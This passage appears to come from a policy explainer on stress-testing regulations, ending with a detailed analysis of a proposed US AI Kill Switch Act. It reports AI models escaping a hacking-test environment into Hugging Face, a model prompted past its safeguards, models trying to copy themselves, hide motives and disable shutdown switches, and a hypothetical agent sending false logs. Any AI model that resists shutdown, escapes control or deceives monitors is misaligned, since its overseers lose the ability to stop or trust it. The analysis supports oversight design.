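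Trials can compare several versions of a rule at once. From 2016 to 2018, American exchanges tested wider steps between the prices at which investors could offer to trade small companies' stocks, with 400 stocks in each of three test groups. Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 14 to 24% in those groups and by 0.7% in the comparison group. According to Finextra's *SEC tick-size pilot cost investors over $300m*, the trading technology firm Pragma estimated that the trial cost ordinary investors more than $300 million. The trial was expensive, but a permanent rule covering every small company would have cost more.

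### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company try a product on real customers for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and often with some rules relaxed. AI companies also use the word "sandbox" for the isolated computing environments where they run hacking tests, but those are different. A regulator can also use a regulatory sandbox to test a draft rule by observing how companies interpret the wording, what safeguards they build to comply, and how often those safeguards activate by mistake.

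A sandbox's small scale limits the harm from mistakes, but it also hides some of them. Fifty solar roofs in a sandbox could all switch off at 50.2 hertz without disturbing the grid. The companies that volunteer may also be unusually careful, and they know that the regulator is watching. A successful sandbox is therefore good evidence that a company can comply with a rule, but it gives little evidence of what will happen when every company complies.

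### What consultation caught in California

Most regulators already use public consultation, which finds a different kind of problem. The California DMV invited comments on its new driverless vehicle rules in three rounds: April to June 2025, December 2025, and January to February 2026. It reworded the emergency geofencing duty to match state law and changed several other requirements that could have had side effects.

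| Possible side effect | What the department did |
| --- | --- |
| Revising the guide for emergency crews every quarter could leave them unsure which version applied | Asked for a review once a year |
| A ban on carrying hazardous materials could cover ordinary cleaning products | Limited it to loads that need a hazard placard under federal rules |
| Publishing instructions for overriding a car could help someone misuse them | Limited the override requirements to cars that have such a system |
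| Treating certain changes as permit modifications could delay improvements in how cars deal with emergency crews | Removed the requirement |

The third answer is the weakest because it doesn't address misuse of the cars that have an override. The others fix real problems with almost no downside, and a reader can find those problems by comparing the draft with daily practice.

The department also removed a requirement that might have been useful in a blackout. An earlier draft would have made companies report how quickly they could retrieve stranded cars, as well as the locations and staffing of their retrieval crews. Commenters objected that these details keep changing. The final rules require only a description of the team's roles and responsibilities, although the department can request more information about particular incidents.

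The December round closed two days before the San Francisco blackout, and the last round opened a month after it, but neither led to a limit on how long cars may wait for remote staff. Companies have a strong reason to object to a requirement that is expensive or that their cars cannot meet, but less reason to point out that their own staff could be overwhelmed, so the regulator has to test for that itself.

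### Choosing the right test

The six ways in which a safeguard can weaken a system call for different tests.

| What could go wrong | Most useful test | What the test must include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An added part breaks | Failure modes and effects analysis | Damage outside the part itself |
| The system depends on something new | STPA, then a sandbox | A deliberate loss of whatever it depends on |
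| Many units respond alike | Simulation | The number of units expected years from now |
| A control helps the wrong person | STPA, then an exercise | Someone playing the attacker |
| Everyone draws on one reserve | Load test or multi-party exercise | Demand from all users at once |
| People or firms change their behaviour | Trial with a comparison group | Effects that spread between the groups |

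The table omits consultation because it can reveal any of these problems, if someone who knows about one has a reason to mention it. Consultation works better after the other tests, when the regulator can publish the results and ask people to challenge them.

### How well do the tests predict failures?

There seems to be no public record of how often these tests correctly predict a rule's side effects. The predicted German blackout never happened, and nobody can know whether it would have. The warning was still convincing, because the frequency had reached the threshold before and engineers could add up the capacity that would switch off.

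The Bank of England says its exercise was not a forecast. The results depended on the firms' positions in October 2023, which soon changed. Hedge funds, for example, went from net lenders to large borrowers in the government bond repo market during 2024. The finding that firms were relying on loans they might not get is probably more reliable than any of the exact sums.

False alarms are likely to be common. Suppose analysts write 200 scenarios for a draft rule, and ten of them would lead to serious harm. If their tests flag eight of those ten and 20% of the other 190, they will get 46 warnings, 38 of them false. That many false alarms is acceptable if most warnings lead to a small change in wording, as they did in California, but a warning alone would be a poor reason to abandon a rule.

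A more expensive response requires a stronger warning to justify it. Spending €175 million to prevent a €10 billion blackout is worthwhile if the chance of the blackout is above 1.75%. If engineers had noticed the problem in 2005, they could have spread the thresholds in the original standard for almost nothing, and a much weaker warning would have justified the change.

Regulators could learn how good their tests are by recording every warning raised in testing when they adopt a rule, then checking a few years later whether each one came true. The warnings they rejected would be the most informative, since nobody would have acted to prevent the predicted problems.

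### When a rule cannot wait

Testing takes time, and people may be harmed while a useful rule is delayed. California's consultation took more than nine months from the first round to the last. The Bank of England published its results 17 months after launching its exercise. The short-selling trial took almost three years from announcement to abolition. If a rule would save ten lives a month, delaying it by nine months would mean 90 more deaths, so a test that slow would need a good chance of preventing comparable harm.

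Regulators can act before they finish every test. A few people could probably do a basic STPA of a short rule in days, and a simple simulation may not take much longer. Slower tests can continue after the rule takes effect, provided the regulator can still change it.

A *sunset date*, on which a rule expires unless someone renews it, keeps that option open. The short-selling trial ran under such a rule. The SEC's *Order Extending Term of Short Sale Pilot* (2006) moved the end of the trial from April 2006 to August 2007, when the rule was due to expire, so that staff could finish their analysis. But a sunset date ends only the legal duty. If a rule has put equipment on 400,000 roofs, it will still be there after the rule expires. Companies may also choose a cheap, temporary way to comply if they expect the rule to lapse.

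Rules about equipment usually work better when their duties are introduced in stages. Germany first allowed new solar installations to use safer settings, then required them to, and only then ordered changes to existing ones. This stopped the problem from growing while engineers worked out how to fix the existing installations. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) also proposed starting with the largest installations, so that each visit would correct more generating capacity. It suggested 6 to 12 months for those above 100 kilowatts and 2 to 4 years for those of 30 kilowatts or less.

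A mandatory review can catch problems that appear only as a technology spreads, but one held on a fixed date may come too late. A ten-year review of the German rule would have taken place in about 2015, when the capacity at risk had been above the reserve for years. The standard could instead have required a review before the capacity set to switch off at 50.2 hertz reached 3 GW. For driverless cars, the trigger could be the number of cars per remote assistant. Someone would have to count the cars and staff regularly, and the regulator would need the power to stop a fleet from growing until the review was finished.

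## What would a stress test of the AI Kill Switch Act find?

A *stress test of a rule* is a structured attempt to find conditions in which complying with the rule causes harm, made before the rule becomes law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is a good candidate for one because it is short and Congress can still change it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test.

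### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or runs a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

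The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would write a rule requiring each company to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of the following counts, unless it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

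- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

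After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may determine that a covered incident has occurred and order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed, which CISA then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

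The bill has some safeguards against side effects. When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The British shutdown proposal has no equivalent duty. But the American duty applies only when the Secretary writes the rule, so the Secretary could issue an order months later without checking who depends on the system.

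Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, when it would lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, John Kennedy tried in September to fast-track a different bill, which would require a kill switch but let AI companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

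### When an order would be unsafe

An illustrative STPA of the bill starts with two opposing losses. People could die because nobody stopped a dangerous system, or because someone stopped a system they depended on. The corresponding hazards are a dangerous system that keeps running and an essential service that loses its AI with no working substitute.

In the bill's control structure, the Secretary gives orders to the company, which controls the system that hospitals, banks and other customers use. The Secretary receives information through the company's reports and CISA's audits, but the bill provides no way for customers to report back. CISA checks whether the company obeyed, and the Secretary's report to Congress does not have to describe the consequences. The Secretary could therefore receive confirmation that an order had worked while a hospital was struggling without its software.

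| Unsafe order | How it could happen | Protection in the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing when needed | A dangerous agent runs on a small firm's servers, where no covered company can stop it | The Secretary can widen coverage by rule |
| Given when not needed | A system pursues an unintended but harmless goal | The action must be proportionate, and the Secretary must consult two other officials |
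| Too early | The system stops before a hospital has moved to a backup | The Secretary must consider backups when writing the rule |
| Too late | The company takes 15 days to report a fast-moving incident | The Secretary can act on information from elsewhere |
| In force too long | The order has no end date | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, or go to court |

The bill's broad definition of loss of control could lead to unnecessary orders. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend, but the bill does not require the action to be risky. A coding assistant that loosened a safety setting without permission might qualify. Companies would have to report such events too, so CISA could receive many trivial reports and overlook a serious one.

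The 15-day deadline is also slow for an emergency. In an August op-ed, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), Lieu's office noted that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If a company noticed a similar incident on the first day, it could report it 11 days after it ended and still comply.

If the company took the full 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of a mistaken order and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, customers would be without the system for seven days before the company learned the result. The bill sets no deadline for a court to decide.

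Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ask who should decide to shut down an AI system, what the shutdown should cover, and when it is justified. The House bill is clear about who decides: one official, after consulting two others. It is only partly clear about what gets shut down, since each order could cover anything from one account to the whole system. It is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. The same definition that may cover a harmless coding assistant would probably not cover the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, in which researchers had prompted the model past its safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or killed anyone, and the researchers had chosen the goal.

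The Act may also contain a drafting error, as the case of Fable 5 shows. The model was three days old when the government acted, so it had no revenue from the previous year. If the $500 million revenue test applies to each system separately, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, even if it was the most capable in the world. Regulators could interpret the test as covering all of a company's large models together, and the Secretary could clarify it by rule, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

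### When every customer moves to the backup at once

Suppose a hospital network uses a covered model to flag urgent scans, and an order shuts the model down. Subsection (b)(2) of the bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring AI companies to be able to move such work to a backup. The hospital's access to a backup therefore depends partly on a rule that nobody has written. Even a strong rule would bind only the AI company, so the hospital would still have to connect its software to the backup and check that it worked.

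When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The House bill's thresholds would exempt nearly all medical software from that duty, but software built on a covered model would still stop working if the model did.

A backup can also be too small. In an example with invented numbers, the hospital network and nine other customers each send the model 1,000 requests a minute, and the AI company keeps an older model as a backup that can answer 6,000 a minute. Each customer tests the backup separately and has no trouble, because one customer uses only a sixth of its capacity. Then an order shuts down the main model, and all ten customers switch to the backup at once, sending it 10,000 requests a minute.

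| Arrangement | Hospital requests answered per minute | Other requests answered per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All customers share the backup equally | 600 of 1,000 | 5,400 of 9,000 |
| The backup serves the hospital first | 1,000 of 1,000 | 5,000 of 9,000 |
| The main model slows to 40% of its normal load, and the backup takes the rest | 1,000 of 1,000 | 9,000 of 9,000 |

If customers' software automatically resends each unanswered request a minute later, the backup receives 14,000 requests in the second minute and 50,000 in the eleventh. By then it can answer only 12% of them.

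Putting the hospital first requires no extra capacity, but the AI company has to know in advance which customers are critical. Slowing the main model avoids the shortage altogether, which is a good argument for the bill's graduated measures. But slowing the model would be a poor choice if it were attacking someone, since it could continue the attack at a slower pace.

The shutdown in this example would be classed as *required*. If the rule called for a backup without specifying its size, the shortage of backup capacity would be classed as *compliance design*. A hospital's decision to rely on the model without arranging any fallback would be *voluntary*.

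Customers might also learn of an order only when the system stops. Under subsection (c)(2), the company's duty to notify them begins after it receives the order, and applies only "to the extent practicable". The company could warn a hospital and wait an hour before shutting the system down, but it would risk a fine for the delay. CISA's rule could require companies to keep emergency contacts and plans for critical customers, but it would be safer for the statute to guarantee a warning period. In the meantime, TechTarget suggests that customers' technology chiefs consider a supplier's ability to slow or stop its AI when they negotiate contracts.

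### Is a kill switch a backdoor?

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the proposed switches backdoors, meaning deliberate weaknesses in a system. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. The following year, researchers found a serious flaw that unauthorised people could exploit. The article accepts that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, while a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. It argues that power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents, so a switch that can stop the agents endangers all of these systems. The Washington Examiner's op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also argues that the switch would create new risks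 for critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters worry about.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the bill does not give the government its own access to AI systems. CISA would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with the company's controls. Companies that host their own models already have such controls, as Anthropic showed in June, and an attacker who took them over could misuse them with or without the bill.

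However, the bill gives impostors a new opportunity. Subsection (c) does not specify how an order reaches a company or how the company can tell that it is genuine. An employee who received a convincing forgery in the middle of the night, with a possible fine of $20 million a day, might shut the system down before checking whether the order was real. The danger depends largely on later rulemaking. CISA could require secure signatures, or it could increase the danger by requiring an automatic link that lets officials stop a system themselves, which would make the comparison to a backdoor much more accurate.

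A keep-alive signal built into data-centre chips would be even more fragile. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested this design, in which a chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker could stop the chips by blocking the messages, without forging anything, and a fault in the authorities' own servers could stop every chip at once. Companies can build much narrower controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account in an emergency. The House bill leaves the choice of design open, so a keep-alive signal would be *compliance design* unless CISA's rule required one.

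### Why a company might stop too much

The fine for defying an order could lead a cautious company to shut down more than the order requires. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. If it is ordered to disable one capability and shuts everything down instead, it loses that revenue. If it disables only that capability and CISA decides it did too little, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. Counting only these sums, the complete shutdown is cheaper if the company thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above about 7%.

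A complete shutdown would cost a company earning $10 billion a year about $27 million a day. That is more than the fine, so the company has no such reason to overreact. The pressure to overreact is strongest on the smallest companies the bill covers.

Subsection (d) reduces this pressure by requiring a hearing before any fine and making CISA consider whether the company acted in good faith. Subsection (e) gives companies 30 days to correct minor or technical violations. But the bill has no penalty for stopping more than an order requires, and much of the harm from doing so would fall on the company's customers. CISA cannot change the maximum fine by rule, though it could write orders that leave little doubt about what they cover. The extra stopping would be *compliance design*, as it was when Anthropic cut off American users in June.

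### The breach the bill might not cover

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown. But CyberScoop objects that the bill's exclusion for structured testing leaves out the incidents that prompted lawmakers to act. The Hugging Face breach also mainly involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

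The breach would arguably still count, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the models had escaped. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. A company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the company did not have to report such a breach.

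The exclusion is sensible because a company could otherwise protect itself by testing less. Testers may deliberately give a model the chance to disable its monitor, and the test has worked if the model takes it, so such a result shouldn't automatically count as an incident. The bill could keep this exclusion and still cover tests that harm outsiders, but Congress would have to make the change. The bill lets the Secretary update the definitions of covered companies and systems, but not the definition of a covered incident.

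### What could happen without the bill

The bill's supporters argue that someone must be able to stop a dangerous AI system, and that no law currently guarantees this. The announcement from Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. In the same announcement, Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that customers will trust AI agents with more important work if developers can stop them. That is a good argument for companies having a shutdown capability, but critics mostly object to giving the government a way to use it.

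The case for giving the government power to shut down AI systems is that a company may not want to stop its own product. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even if they have one, because a shutdown would lose them business. The government can already force a shutdown in some cases, but it has to improvise. In June it used export law, leading to what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls a "de facto global shutdown". The bill would at least require a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court.

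Without a working switch for the AI system itself, officials might have to shut down much more than that system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control. The first are monitoring, withdrawing the system's credentials and having the developer shut the model down. If those fail, the next are closing the data centre, cutting its network connections and finally cutting its power. Each of these last three steps could also stop unrelated services. Cutting the power might not work, because on-site generators and batteries can keep a data centre running. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that American authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

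Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which the House bill might not help either. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented servers. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The original developer might be covered, but it could not stop a copy running on someone else's servers. They think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

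An AI system might also resist a shutdown. According to Semafor, models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. The bill counts sabotaging a shutdown and hiding from a monitor as incidents in themselves, so the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt.

The duty to maintain a working switch is probably worth having. It adds little danger at companies that already control their own servers, and it could reveal controls that do not work. The emergency power is harder to judge, because its value depends on how often a company would refuse to stop a dangerous system. The only prominent example is the June dispute, in which the two sides disagreed about whether the system was dangerous enough to stop.

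### Changes and drills

Most of the problems have fairly simple remedies, and a drill could show whether each one works.

| Problem | Depends on later rulemaking? | Change | Drill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup missing or too small | Mostly | Companies keep enough backup capacity for all critical customers at once, and serve them first | Move every critical customer to the backup in the same hour and count unanswered requests |
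| Notice comes after the order | Partly | Critical customers get a warning before a shutdown, unless waiting would increase the danger | Send a test warning at night and time the replies |
| An impostor sends an order | Yes | Two officials sign each order separately, and the company confirms it over a second channel | Send a forged order, then a genuine one while the usual channel is down |
| Fines encourage a wider stop | No | Each order lists what must stop, and a company that promptly does exactly that faces no fine | Give several companies the same narrow order on paper and compare what each would stop |
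| Testing exclusion hides an incident | No | The exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test, even if the company has not released it | Replay the Hugging Face timeline and mark when the Secretary could first have acted |
| Order lasts too long | No | An order expires after seven days unless the Secretary renews it with reasons | Shut down and restart an isolated copy, and time how long services take to recover |

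These changes could have side effects. Requiring a second signature would delay an urgent order if one official was asleep or travelling, so each official would need a deputy. A warning to customers could reach an attacker, or the AI system itself if it could read the company's messages, so the company should warn only the customers who need it, over a channel the system cannot see. If an order expired automatically, a dangerous system could come back into use, so the Secretary would have to be able to renew the order quickly.

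The drills should also test the officials. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists questions that a government may have to answer before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. A drill could give officials incomplete information and a few hours to answer. Halfway through, a company could call with the kind of feedback the bill leaves out, such as a report that the proposed intervention would also disable a hospital's software.

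The bill's timetable leaves little time for any of this. CISA would have 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing the standards. Congress could keep the 90-day deadline for the basic stop functions, which companies that host their own models mostly have already. It could then set the backup requirements after the first full drill has measured how much capacity customers need.
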